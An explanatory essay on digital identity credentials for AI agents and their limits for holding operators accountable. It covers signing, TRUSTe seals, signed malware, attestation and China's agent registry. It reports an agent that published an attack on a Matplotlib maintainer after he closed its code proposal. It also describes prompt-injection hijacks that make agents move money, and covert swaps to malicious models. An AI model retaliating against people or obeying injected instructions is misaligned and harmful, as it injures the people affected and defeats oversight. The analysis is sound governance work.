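# Identity credentials for AI agents as a means of holding operators accountable

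## What an agent's identity credential contains

An identity credential for an AI agent is a digitally signed statement that links the agent to a person or company. An agent here means an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Anyone who deals with the agent can check the signature and learn which person or company is behind it, or at least whom to ask.

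A case from February 2026 shows why people want such credentials. An account on the code-hosting site GitHub proposed a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged the proposal "clearly AI generated". Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, closed it because the project requires a human in the loop for new code. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh.

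A few days later, Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, that nobody had claimed ownership of it, and that there was "zero traceability to find out who is behind the machine". He could not tell whether a human had ordered the attack or the agent had arrived at it alone, but he needed a name either way. In mid-February the person running the agent came forward, but anonymously, so Shambaugh still had nobody to hold to account. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, this person called the affair a "social experiment" and had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, rotating between several AI models.

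The anonymous experimenter was MJ Rathbun's operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task. Its developers were the companies that built the models and the project behind OpenClaw, the software that turned those models into an agent. The principal is the legal person who answers for an agent's acts. This is usually the operator, but the two can differ, as when an employee sets an agent to work on behalf of a company. In that case, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the company, the employee and the managers who review the agent's actions could each bear some of the responsibility. Outsiders had no link they could follow from MJ Rathbun to a principal.

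### How a credential works

A credential depends on a key pair, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. The holder's software uses the private key and a message to compute a signature, a short string of data that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this message.

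An agent's identity credential is a signed statement linking the agent's public key to a person or organization. The key alone does not show whose it is, so an issuer has to check. The issuer might be a specialist firm, a public registry or a company's own IT department. It checks a passport, a company registration or an existing account, then writes the statement and signs it with its own private key. Secure websites already work this way. An authority issues a certificate confirming that a key belongs to a domain name, and browsers warn users about sites that have no valid certificate.

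Suppose a small travel company runs an agent that books hotel rooms. When the agent contacts a hotel's booking service, it sends a signed request and a credential. The entries below are invented, and real formats differ.

| Field | Example | What the service can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Agent 0192 | Distinguish this agent from the company's others in its logs |
| Principal | Harbour Lane Travel Ltd, or a reference number that only the issuer can resolve | Know whom to pursue, or whom to ask |
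| Software | Product name, version and developer | Report a fault |
| Authority | Book rooms up to €400 a night | Refuse anything beyond it |
| Agent's public key | A long number | Check the signature on the request |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | Refuse the credential after that time |
| Revocation address | A page the issuer maintains | Check for early cancellation |
| Issuer's name and signature | A registry the hotel recognises | Check that the credential is genuine |

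The service then makes four checks. The issuer's signature has to match the credential, the expiry time has to lie in the future, and the issuer's list of cancelled credentials must not include this one. Finally, the signature on the request has to match the public key inside the credential. Without that final check an impostor could copy the credential out of an old request and attach it to a new one. The credential is not a secret, but the private key is. (A time stamp inside the signed request stops the impostor from simply replaying the whole thing.)

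Revocation cancels a credential before its expiry date, for example because someone has stolen the private key or the agent has started to misbehave. Short lifetimes achieve much of the same effect more simply, because the issuer can decline to renew a credential that lasts only an hour. Short lifetimes also suit agents that create sub-agents for a few minutes' work and then delete them.

For accountability, however, the records matter more than the credential's lifetime. A victim may discover the harm months after the credential has expired, and tracing the operator then depends on what records the issuer and the service have kept. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) leaves the retention period open but points to financial institutions, which must keep records for set periods.

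### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

The fields in the hotel example serve different purposes, which Chan and colleagues distinguish in their 2025 paper. *Identity binding* means checking a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car number plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. Binding an agent does not require publishing a name, just as a number plate does not show the driver's name to passers-by. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only when someone needs it for legal action, much as internet providers share subscriber information in a criminal investigation.

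*Certification* records an assessor's claims about how the agent itself operates, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy its operator has authorised, and whether it deletes sensitive information after a task. The assessor may be an outside auditor, the user or the company that deployed the agent. In the last two cases, the claims are about as reliable as any other self-description.

An *agent ID* is, at minimum, a unique identifier for one agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. The 2024 paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Agents need the same precision because two instances of one model can behave quite differently, for instance when an attacker has hijacked one of them. An ID can also point to the agent that created the instance. In Chan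 and colleagues' example, a scammer's agent creates sub-agents at several vendors and has them make phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, and police follow the links back to the original user. Chan and colleagues concede that tracing internet addresses might lead to the same person, but more slowly.

A credential can give strong evidence on one of these points and none on another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of thirty prominent agents, explains that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs every request it sends to a website, and that the website can check the signature against a published key. The signature proves that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but it does not identify who set the task. To find that out, someone would need OpenAI's account records.

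*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model (its trained weights), an agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), a workload (one process running on one machine) and a delegation (authority that a person or organisation has granted). Only the delegation can be traced to someone with legal standing. The delegated authority should narrow at each step, so that a sub-agent never has more than the agent that created it. But no deployed standard lets a service verify a delegation that has passed through several agents, so the hotel might know which process is calling but not on whose behalf.

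Before anyone can rely on an agent ID, according to the 2024 paper, four conditions have to hold:

1. The ID that arrives is identical to the one its author created.
2. The author that the ID names really did create it.
3. The ID belongs to the agent instance that presents it.
4. The recipient trusts the author.

Three attacks correspond to the first three conditions. In tampering, an attacker alters the ID in transit, and an ordinary encrypted connection prevents this. In ID spoofing, an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a reputable author. A digital signature prevents this if a third party vouches for who owns the signing key. In instance spoofing, an attacker attaches a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Binding the ID to each thing the agent sends, as the signed request does in the hotel example, protects against this unless someone has stolen the private key. Google Cloud also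 ties an agent's credentials to the environment the agent runs in, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

Cryptography cannot guarantee the fourth condition. Chan and colleagues set it aside, and they also treat accuracy separately from verifiability, because an ID's author can make mistakes about its contents. If a fraudster fools the issuer, the resulting credential will still pass every technical check.

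### From the harmful act to payment

The argument for using identity credentials to hold operators accountable is that they help mainly after a harm, when the victim or the authorities can use them to find the operator and impose a sanction. Operators who expect to be found and sanctioned have a reason to take care beforehand. A credential reveals little about how an agent will behave, because a correctly identified operator can still run a careless or malicious agent.

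In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean tying every action an AI takes to some human principal. They compare it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who is behind a transaction. Flanagan (2026) says in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. One of her examples is an agent that buys something its user had specifically told it not to buy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that investigators of a harm have to establish both which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted.

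Credentials have other uses. Chan and colleagues expect identity binding to make strangers more willing to deal with an agent, but mostly because they could obtain redress if something went wrong, so this benefit depends on the same argument. Their other example does not depend on redress. Admitting only one agent per verified person to an online vote helps protect it from someone who creates many fake identities to pose as a crowd, even if no court is involved. The claim about accountability therefore concerns the main value of credentials where agents harm outsiders, and does not rule out other benefits.

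Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but will not be enough, because agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, and penalizing the human is then a weak way to change what the agent does. They want the law to act on AI systems directly, through a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by humans, that has assets it can lose. The law would still require the human owners to be identifiable, so the agents would remain linked to people.

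A credential helps hold an operator accountable only if four steps succeed. First, someone has to connect the harmful act to a particular agent, and second, connect that agent to a principal. Third, a court has to have power over the principal and find it liable. Fourth, the principal has to have the money to pay. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about 41 per cent of harms would end in payment. A credential makes the first two steps more likely to succeed but doesn't affect the other two. In Shambaugh's case, the first step needed no help because the agent published under its own name, but the second step failed. Even if he had known the operator's name, he would still have needed a valid legal claim, a court with power over the operator, and an operator able to pay.

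### Adoption at the end of 2026

Regulators and large developers increasingly treat *traceable identity* as a basic requirement for agents. This means that each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify, with credentials that cover a limited range of actions, expire after a set time and cannot be transferred to another agent. The identifier should let counterparties check whom they are dealing with, investigators attribute an action afterwards, and someone intervene when the agent malfunctions. Singapore's framework for agents, from January 2026, includes identity management for individual agents, and a US government initiative on agent standards began the following month. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses the agent-identity layer that China has built as national infrastructure, and finds that leading vendors of agent-management software already regard "no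 anonymous agents" as a baseline.

On the open web, anonymous agents are still the norm. Of the thirty agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven publish stable identifying details that a website can use to recognise them, and 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), an article by an outside contributor to VentureBeat, reports more recent figures from Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against bots. In the third quarter of 2026, 97.7 per cent of the agent sessions that Arkose classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose made that classification itself and has a commercial interest in the result, so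 the exact percentage deserves little weight, but it fits what the Index found.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run agents on shared API keys, which are password-like strings that give software access to a service. If five agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, the service's log cannot show which one did it. Investigators need to identify the agent before they can trace the deletion to the agent's principal.

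The standards are unfinished too. In their review of ten standards and guidance documents, Otsuka and colleagues judge authentication the most mature part. OAuth, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons, works well when a user delegates to one agent, but it can't trace delegation through a chain of agents. No single standard covers an agent's identity from issue to retirement. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the subject at its recent meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, participants were still discussing whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it. She also worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent could let services piece together its user's activities across many sites.

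Where services should require a credential is also unsettled. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, focused on services that agents use to move large sums of money or contact people. They thought agents without an ID should keep some access. A requirement limited to those services would probably not cover a blog post like MJ Rathbun's.

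## Why a credential does not predict how an agent will behave

When the hotel in the earlier example receives a valid credential from Harbour Lane Travel's agent, it learns which company to contact if something goes wrong, but not whether the agent will book one room or forty. The agent's behaviour depends on the company's instructions, what the agent reads while it works and the model it runs on, all of which can change while the credential stays the same.

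### What can change while a credential stays valid

Suppose Harbour Lane tells its agent on Monday to book the cheapest suitable room for each customer. On Tuesday, with a festival coming up, it tells the same agent to reserve every room in town and cancel any it cannot resell. The model, software and private key are the same on both days, so every signature matches. The spending limit of €400 a night does not prevent the Tuesday bookings, because each one is below it. An agent ID lets a service distinguish this agent from the company's others, but the service has to observe their behaviour before it knows which one might cause problems.

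Outsiders can change an agent's behaviour too. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. Chan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes an agent drain its user's bank account. The hijacked agent still has its own private key, so it signs the transfer as usual and passes all the bank's checks. Revocation is little help at that moment, because nobody has stolen the key and the operator may not know anything is wrong. Agent IDs could make such attacks easier, because if a log of an agent's activity leaks, an attacker can see which websites the agent visits often and plant instructions there.

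The model may also change. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who registers an agent under a valid identifier, lets it build a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. Some identity schemes try to guard against this by putting a hash of the model (a short fingerprint computed from its files) in the agent's record. Ramil and colleagues object that in the scheme they examined, nothing compares that hash with the model actually running.

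Changes made in good faith cause a similar problem. When a developer updates the model or an operator connects the agent to a new payment tool, earlier observations of the agent become a less reliable guide to its behavior. Short-lived credentials would solve this only if the issuer tested the agent again at each renewal, and an issuer that checks only passports and company registrations does not test the agent at all.

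Even on the day it issues a credential, the issuer has checked the operator's identity, not the agent's conduct. Website certificates have the same limit. To get a basic certificate, an applicant has to show control of a domain name. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address does control it, so the authority issues a valid certificate and the victim's browser opens an encrypted connection to the fake bank. The system has worked as designed, and the encryption protects the victim's password from eavesdroppers, but the fraudster still receives it.

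### Privacy seals and adverse selection

Older certificates have existed long enough for researchers to compare them with their holders' conduct. One was the privacy seal that the company TRUSTe sold to websites. As a certification, it should have predicted behaviour better than proof of identity alone.

Edelman (2009) found, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, that websites with TRUSTe's seal were about twice as likely to fail safety tests as websites without it. He looked up about half a million of the most popular websites in the records of SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 failed (5.4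 per cent), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5 per cent).

The TRUSTe sites still did significantly worse when Edelman compared only sites that had forms or downloads. He made this comparison because sites with seals might do worse simply by being more complicated, with more forms and downloads and so more ways to fail. The TRUSTe sites also did worse when he allowed for popularity and type of domain.

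TRUSTe had already disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy, and that some of the offenders Edelman named had left the programme. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe had a point, because SiteAdvisor's test did not match the seal's rules, which set no limit on how much email a site could send. But an overly strict test would also fail sites without the seal, so strictness alone does not explain the gap between the two groups. A visitor who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct would have been misled whether or not the test was too strict.

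Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, meaning that the least trustworthy sites were the most eager to get the seal. It gave dubious shops a reputation they could not have earned, while well-known shops gained little from it. TRUSTe relied largely on sites' self-assessments, and the sites paid its fees. It had revoked two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a change.

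None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, but by January 2006, 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members were. Edelman had no test results from the 1990s, so he judged the early members by their later conduct. He suggests that users were slow to notice that the membership had worsened, which let newer members profit from the older ones' reputation.

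Stricter screening seems to have avoided adverse selection. BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, required applicants to belong to a local branch and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample failed. These numbers are too small to establish that its sites were better than average, but they show no sign of adverse selection. However, BBBOnLine struggled to operate at scale. It had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones. An issuer that wanted to screen AI agents as carefully would face many more applicants, and any agent could change soon after it was inspected.

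### Signed malware

Code-signing certificates are a closer match for agents' identity credentials. A certificate authority checks who a software publisher is but does not inspect the programs that the publisher then signs. Windows displays the publisher's verified name when one of these programs asks for extra privileges.

For *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras examined 153,853 signed Windows files, drawn from antivirus reports from millions of computers. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. This left 189 pieces of malware with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. Attackers had probably stolen a legitimate publisher's key for 72 of the certificates. They had obtained 22 by impersonating real companies, such as a Korean delivery firm, and five through shell companies. It was unclear how they had obtained most of the others.

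Malware authors rarely seem to have signed malware in their own names, but Kim and colleagues partly assumed this. When a certificate named someone with no connection to software, they inferred that the identity had been stolen, because they doubted that a malware author would reveal a real name.

Before looking for malware, the researchers removed 268,404 files signed with 2,648 certificates that belonged to publishers of "potentially unwanted programs", such as adware that fills the screen with advertisements. These publishers typically sign with certificates that an authority has legitimately issued to them, so they evidently had little to fear from being named. Identity checks gave criminals a reason to steal or borrow a name, and did little to discourage people whose bad conduct was unlikely to be punished. Many harms by AI agents, such as spam or abusive bookings, could also go unpunished.

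Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, studied files collected between 2006 and 2024 and found that attackers had signed malware with 11,797 certificates from public certificate authorities. The authorities had revoked about 18 per cent of them. In one case, Sectigo revoked two certificates after antivirus software detected the malware in June 2021. The same attacker then used fake identities to obtain 16 more from Sectigo, which eventually revoked only seven of those. Industry rules already required authorities to refuse new certificates to anyone known to have intentionally signed suspect code.

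The holder of another certificate, issued in 2016, signed more than 60 harmless files with it before signing malware, including a sample linked to the hacking group APT27. Anyone who checked the holder's record after the first 60 files would have found nothing wrong. The issuing authority can no longer revoke the certificate because the authority's own certificate, which it needs to authenticate the revocation, has expired. Zhao and colleagues found 3,789 abused certificates that can't be revoked for the same reason.

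Some attackers did not have to deal with a certificate authority because they could buy certificates from underground vendors. This trade was well established by the time Kozák, Kwon and colleagues investigated four of the leading vendors in *Issued for Abuse* (2018). Other firms handled the paperwork more openly. InstallCore, a platform for distributing adware, offered to apply for certificates and sign programs for its clients. Zhao and colleagues traced a single key to 251 certificates, which carried 89 names from 26 countries, and all the files signed with them belonged to InstallCore's family of software. They suspect that the platform reused the key for convenience. If so, the certificates named many publishers while one intermediary controlled the signing. A company that hosts agents and signs their requests for thousands of customers could create the same confusion about who controls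 the signing.

Neither study can show how likely a signed program is to be harmful, because both started from files that antivirus products had flagged. Signed software may well be safer on average than unsigned software, but defenders can rely too much on a signature. Kim and colleagues copied old signatures onto five pieces of ransomware. Although the signatures did not match the files, they caused 34 antivirus products to miss at least some copies of malware that the products had detected without the signature. A booking service that skips its fraud checks for agents with credentials would make a similar mistake.

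### Proving which program ran

There are ways to learn more about an agent than who runs it. *Code attestation* provides evidence of which program is running, so that a stolen key is no longer enough to impersonate an agent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a prototype called BAID that works roughly as follows:

1. The operator computes one fingerprint of the agent's program and another of its configuration, which includes its standing rules, and registers both on a blockchain.
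2. Before the agent starts, the system checks the operator's face against a stored template, and the configuration against the registered fingerprint.
3. The agent runs inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*. This is software that executes a program and produces a mathematical proof that this particular program turned certain inputs into a certain output. Other people can check the proof without seeing the private inputs.
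4. Each new proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can skip a step, such as approval of a payment, or change the order.

If an attacker substitutes a different program, its fingerprint will not match and the attacker cannot produce a valid proof. BAID would also have made Harbour Lane's change of plan harder to hide, at least if the company had written the new policy into the agent's standing rules. But the hotel would see only a fingerprint of those rules, so it could tell whether they had changed since registration but not whether they were any good. The company could also give the agent a new task without changing the rules.

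The proof leaves a bigger gap around the language model, which usually runs on a vendor's servers, outside the virtual machine. BAID treats the model's replies as external data. It can prove that a reply came unaltered from, say, OpenAI's server, but not which model wrote it or whether acting on it was sensible. Similarly, if a web page contained injected instructions, BAID could prove that the page came from the named site and that the agent's program processed it correctly, even if those instructions had led the agent to send money to a thief.

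Attestation is also slow. On an ordinary Apple computer, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce, though less than a tenth of a second to check. At about 38 seconds per exchange with the model, the proofs alone for a task with a hundred exchanges would take more than an hour to compute.

Ramil and colleagues propose detecting a swapped model by its behaviour instead. Their system would compare measurements of the running agent with those expected from its declared model, and raise an alarm if they diverged. This could work even if an attacker had taken over the issuer. However, a replacement model that behaved normally until it handled a large payment would go undetected until then, and an agent that had always been careless would raise no alarm because it would match its own profile.

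Test results come closest to predicting how an agent will behave. An assessor could put a booking agent through a thousand trial reservations, some with injected instructions, and sign a statement of how often it failed. Attestation could then help show that the operator was still running the program the assessor had tested. Chan and colleagues hope that such certificates would encourage developers to compete on safety, because others could choose to deal only with agents that had them. But they also want certificates to include only what an assessor can feasibly know, and they doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. Sometimes it is simpler to test what the agent produces, as a customer can do when buying code from it.

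This is a good argument for certification, at least where an independent assessor does the testing. But the prediction about the agent's behavior would come from the tests, so the operator's name would be no more informative.

### When willingness to be identified is a good sign

An operator's choice to get a credential might still be indirect evidence of how its agent will behave, through what economists call *signalling*. Operators who expect their agents to cause trouble have more to lose from being traceable, so those who volunteer for a credential may be more careful than those who avoid it.

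Edelman derives the condition under which a certificate is good news about its holder. Applied to agents, it is:

P(credential | careful) > P(credential | careless)

A credential is evidence that an operator is careful only if careful operators are more likely to get one than careless operators are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a credentialed operator is careful equals P(careful) × P(credential | careful) / P(credential). This is higher than the starting estimate, P(careful), only if careful operators get credentials more often than operators in general do. The overall rate is an average across careful and careless operators, so the rate for careful operators exceeds it only if it also exceeds the rate for careless ones.

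The table shows what happens if 90 per cent of all operators are careful. The figures are invented.

| Careful operators who get a credential | Careless operators who get one | Credential holders who are careful |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 96% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 40% | 80% | 82% |

The credential is a good sign in the top row, uninformative in the middle row, and a warning in the bottom row, as TRUSTe's seal was.

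Which row applies depends on what the credential costs each group. Suppose access to services that require a credential is worth €1,000 a year to any operator, and the issuer charges €20. A careful operator has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm during the year, and a careless one has a 20 per cent chance. The penalty is €10,000, but nobody would find an operator without a credential. If an operator with a credential has a one-half chance of being penalised after a harm, the credential costs the careful operator €70 on average (the €20 fee plus €50 in expected penalties). It costs the careless operator an average of €1,020, which is more than the access is worth, so only the careful operator buys it.

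If enforcement is weak and only one harm in ten leads to a penalty, the credential costs the careful operator €30 and the careless one €220, so both buy it and it no longer distinguishes them. The credential separates them only if it costs careless operators more, and here the extra cost comes entirely from the expected penalty. Raising the fee would not usefully restore the signal, because both groups pay the same fee.

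In the code-signing market, Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between what an authority charged for a certificate and how many of its certificates attackers abused. Attackers kept their costs down. Of the certificates they had obtained from authorities under false identities, 84 per cent were valid for one year, usually the cheapest option, compared with 29 per cent of those on harmless software. But Sectigo's share of the abused certificates was well above its share of legitimate signing, while Microsoft's record was much better. This difference suggests that an issuer's vigilance matters more than its prices.

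Wide adoption also weakens the signal. If nearly every useful service demands a credential, access might be worth €5,000 a year instead of €1,000, and even the careless operator in the first example would pay €1,020 for it. Having a credential would then be almost no evidence of the operator's character, although more agents would be traceable. Lacking one is not always a bad sign either, because some careful operators will have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues point out that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers.

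### Is a legal remedy what people want?

If identity is a poor guide to future behaviour, its value must come mostly from what people can do with it after a harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* sets out the most explicit version of this view, the "ex-post attribution thesis". It compares four ways to hold agents accountable: monitoring them, giving them public reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing an action to a legal person afterwards. The thesis is that only tracing has legal force for fraud, injury, breach of contract and other acts with legal consequences. Someone who monitors an anonymous agent perfectly still has no defendant. Ruining an agent's reputation does not compensate the victim, and some harms will get past any safeguard.

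The thesis also requires that the path from action to person work reliably, be open only through proper legal process, and end at a definite person instead of a probable match. The paper comes from organisations involved in China's agent-identity system, which follows this design, so they have an interest in the conclusion. However, they limit the thesis to acts with legal consequences and describe the other three approaches as complementary.

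This is largely right about lawsuits, since a victim who wants damages generally needs someone to sue. But tracing only identifies a defendant, and the paper concedes that this person may be a front for someone else. Tracing also relies on one of its supposed alternatives, watching agents while they run, for the records it needs.

Victims can sometimes get redress without knowing who ran the agent. Chan and colleagues discuss *rollbacks*, which void or undo what an agent has done. If a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer in time, the customer gets the money back without anyone identifying the operator. Legal remedies still require a name, but a victim may care more about the money than about a court judgment.

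Businesses that deal with agents also want to prevent harm. If Harbour Lane's agent makes forty bookings and cancels them all, the hotel could in principle sue the company, since it knows the company's name and address. But the loss may be too small to justify a lawyer, and the hotel would have been better off limiting bookings per customer or requiring a deposit for each room. Prevention matters even more when money cannot repair the damage. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, a court can order the operator to pay, but the payment will not restore the patients' privacy.

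## Finding the person behind an agent

Tracing a harm to a principal takes two sets of records, one connecting the act to an agent and the other connecting the agent to a person or company. Different organisations usually hold them. If Harbour Lane Travel's agent cancels its forty bookings, the hotel's log of signed requests connects the cancellations to the agent's key, and the issuer's files connect the key to the company. A hotel that accepted unsigned requests could not prove which agent made the bookings, however good the issuer's files were.

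China has built a national system in which operators register their agents, so that both records exist before anything goes wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents using the logs of the companies that host language models.

### China's agent-identity layer

The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, operates the Chinese system through a joint venture it controls. The Ministry of Public Security verifies people's identities, and the national internet registry, CNNIC, gives each agent an address similar to an email address.

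*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* is an insiders' account of this system. Its first author, Yifan He, runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture. The other authors work for the Center, CNNIC and the body that manages China's company registrations. Outsiders cannot inspect the system, so they have to take much of the description on trust, although the builders are unusually frank about its weaknesses.

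The builders wrote before the public launch, scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, and gave no figures on use. They intend to publish how often authorities trace an agent, if government data rules allow it. They warn that a low number of traces would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it.

The system is separate from the national standards for connecting agents that China's market regulator released on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that there are seven, including one on identity codes. They cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools, according to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026). A standard can specify what an agent's identity code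 looks like, but someone still has to check which person is behind the code.

Suppose Chen Yu, who lives in Shanghai, wants an agent to sell used cameras for her on an online marketplace. She registers it as follows:

1. Chen opens the Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The ministry confirms to the Center that she is a real person and sends it a reference number, but not her name. The Center will always receive this same number for Chen, while any other organisation would receive a different one. The Center then issues her a digital identifier.
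3. Chen installs the Center's connector software on the computer where her agent runs. The agent has its own key pair. The Center registers the public key and issues a credential linking it to Chen's identifier. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.
4. Whenever the agent calls a service that requires accountability, such as the marketplace, the connector generates a fresh signed proof that the agent belongs to a verified person. This proof is called a *verifiable presentation*. The marketplace checks it and keeps a record.

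Chen goes through the identity check only once. To add another agent, she must deliberately register its key, but she does not need another face scan. Companies register in a similar way, except that the check uses official company records.

The builders call this arrangement *split-knowledge binding*, because no single organisation can connect the agent to Chen by itself.

| Organisation | What it holds | What it lacks |
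|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and Chen's legal identity | Any record of her agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number, Chen's identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| The marketplace | Records of the agent's calls | Any link to a person |

Suppose the agent takes a buyer's money for a camera that does not exist. The marketplace's records show which agent did this. A court or the police can order the Center to hand over the reference number linked to that agent, and then order the ministry to match the number to a name. Only the investigators see both answers, so the Center does not learn Chen's name and the ministry does not learn which agent she ran.

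Neither the marketplace nor the Center can tell the buyer who Chen is, so the buyer has to persuade the authorities to start a trace. The builders argue that any route open to victims would also be open to businesses wanting to unmask their customers. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction makes small claims harder to pursue. Police may have little interest in a missing camera worth €80, whereas a buyer who knew the seller's name could at least send a demand for payment or file a claim. Even a successful trace might lead to someone who had only let the real seller use their name and face. A buyer abroad would also need the Chinese authorities to cooperate.

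### Gaps in the records

A presentation proves that an agent made a call, but not necessarily what it said. If the marketplace's record shows only that Chen's agent connected at 14:05, the buyer still needs other evidence that the agent promised a camera. Agents can sign individual messages, which would prove what was promised, but the builders had not confirmed whether the system would do this. Signing every message provides better evidence and also creates a more detailed record of what the agent's owner has been doing.

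Services can choose not to ask agents for credentials, and registration is voluntary under current law. An agent can also do harm without using any service that checks credentials, and investigators then have to rely on ordinary evidence.

Sub-agents bring back the problem of shared keys. Chen's agent might create five sub-agents, each dealing with a different buyer. If they use the same connector, they inherit the parent's key pair. Investigators could then tell from the signatures that one of the six agents had invented the camera, but not which one.

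If the only aim is to make Chen pay, it may not matter which of her six agents was at fault. It matters more if she says a buyer hijacked one of them with a prompt injection, since investigators would want to see what that sub-agent had read. The shared credential is also a problem when someone needs to stop the faulty agent, because cancelling the credential stops all six. Separate keys would solve both problems, but Chen would have to register each sub-agent, which is impractical for programs that exist for a few minutes.

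The marketplace also has trouble enforcing bans. It can block the agent that cheated the buyer, but it does not know who Chen is, so she can return the next day with a new agent and no bad reviews. The builders admit that their design makes bans and reviews less effective. As a partial remedy, the Center can revoke Chen's credentials without learning her name, and services would then reject her agents at their next call. It may do so only when an authorised government agency formally asks. The builders have not settled which agencies qualify or how Chen could appeal.

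### Protection from businesses and from the state

Splitting the records protects Chen well against businesses. The marketplace's database lists agents and calls but no names, so hackers who copied it, or anyone who bought the data, wouldn't get Chen's name. The ministry stores only names and the Center stores only agents, so a breach of either one wouldn't reveal who is behind an agent. A single registry would be more dangerous, even with strict access rules, because one breach or one corrupt employee could expose everything.

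The protection is incomplete even against businesses. An agent keeps the same public address everywhere, which allows the cross-site tracking that Flanagan worries about, and the tracked activities may reveal its owner. For example, an agent that books one household's medical appointments identifies that household fairly well, even if the registry conceals the owner's name.

The split offers much less protection against the state. Nothing technical prevents Chinese authorities from compelling both agencies, and the builders say they can lawfully do so. One of the two supposedly separate agencies belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which also oversees the police, so police investigators need outside cooperation only from the Center.

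Abuse would also be hard to detect. The Center logs the reference numbers it hands over, and the ministry logs the numbers it resolves, but nobody can currently combine the two logs into a full list of who has been traced. The system does not notify Chen when someone identifies her. Even if nobody traces her, the Center can see that all her agents share one reference number, which gives it a profile of her activities that a single court order could link to her name. The builders worry about *function creep*, in which a power first used against serious crime gradually extends to minor infractions and routine surveillance.

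The builders considered two alternatives. Under the European Union's digital identity wallet, people hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal each time. This protects them better from the state, but an operator who reveals nothing cannot be traced through the wallet. In a *threshold* scheme, several organisations each hold part of a cryptographic key, and the key cannot be used for a trace unless enough of them combine their parts, for example three out of five. The builders concede that this resists abuse better than their own design. They rejected it because it would have meant re-engineering the national identity service, and they point out that the state would probably appoint all five organisations anyway.

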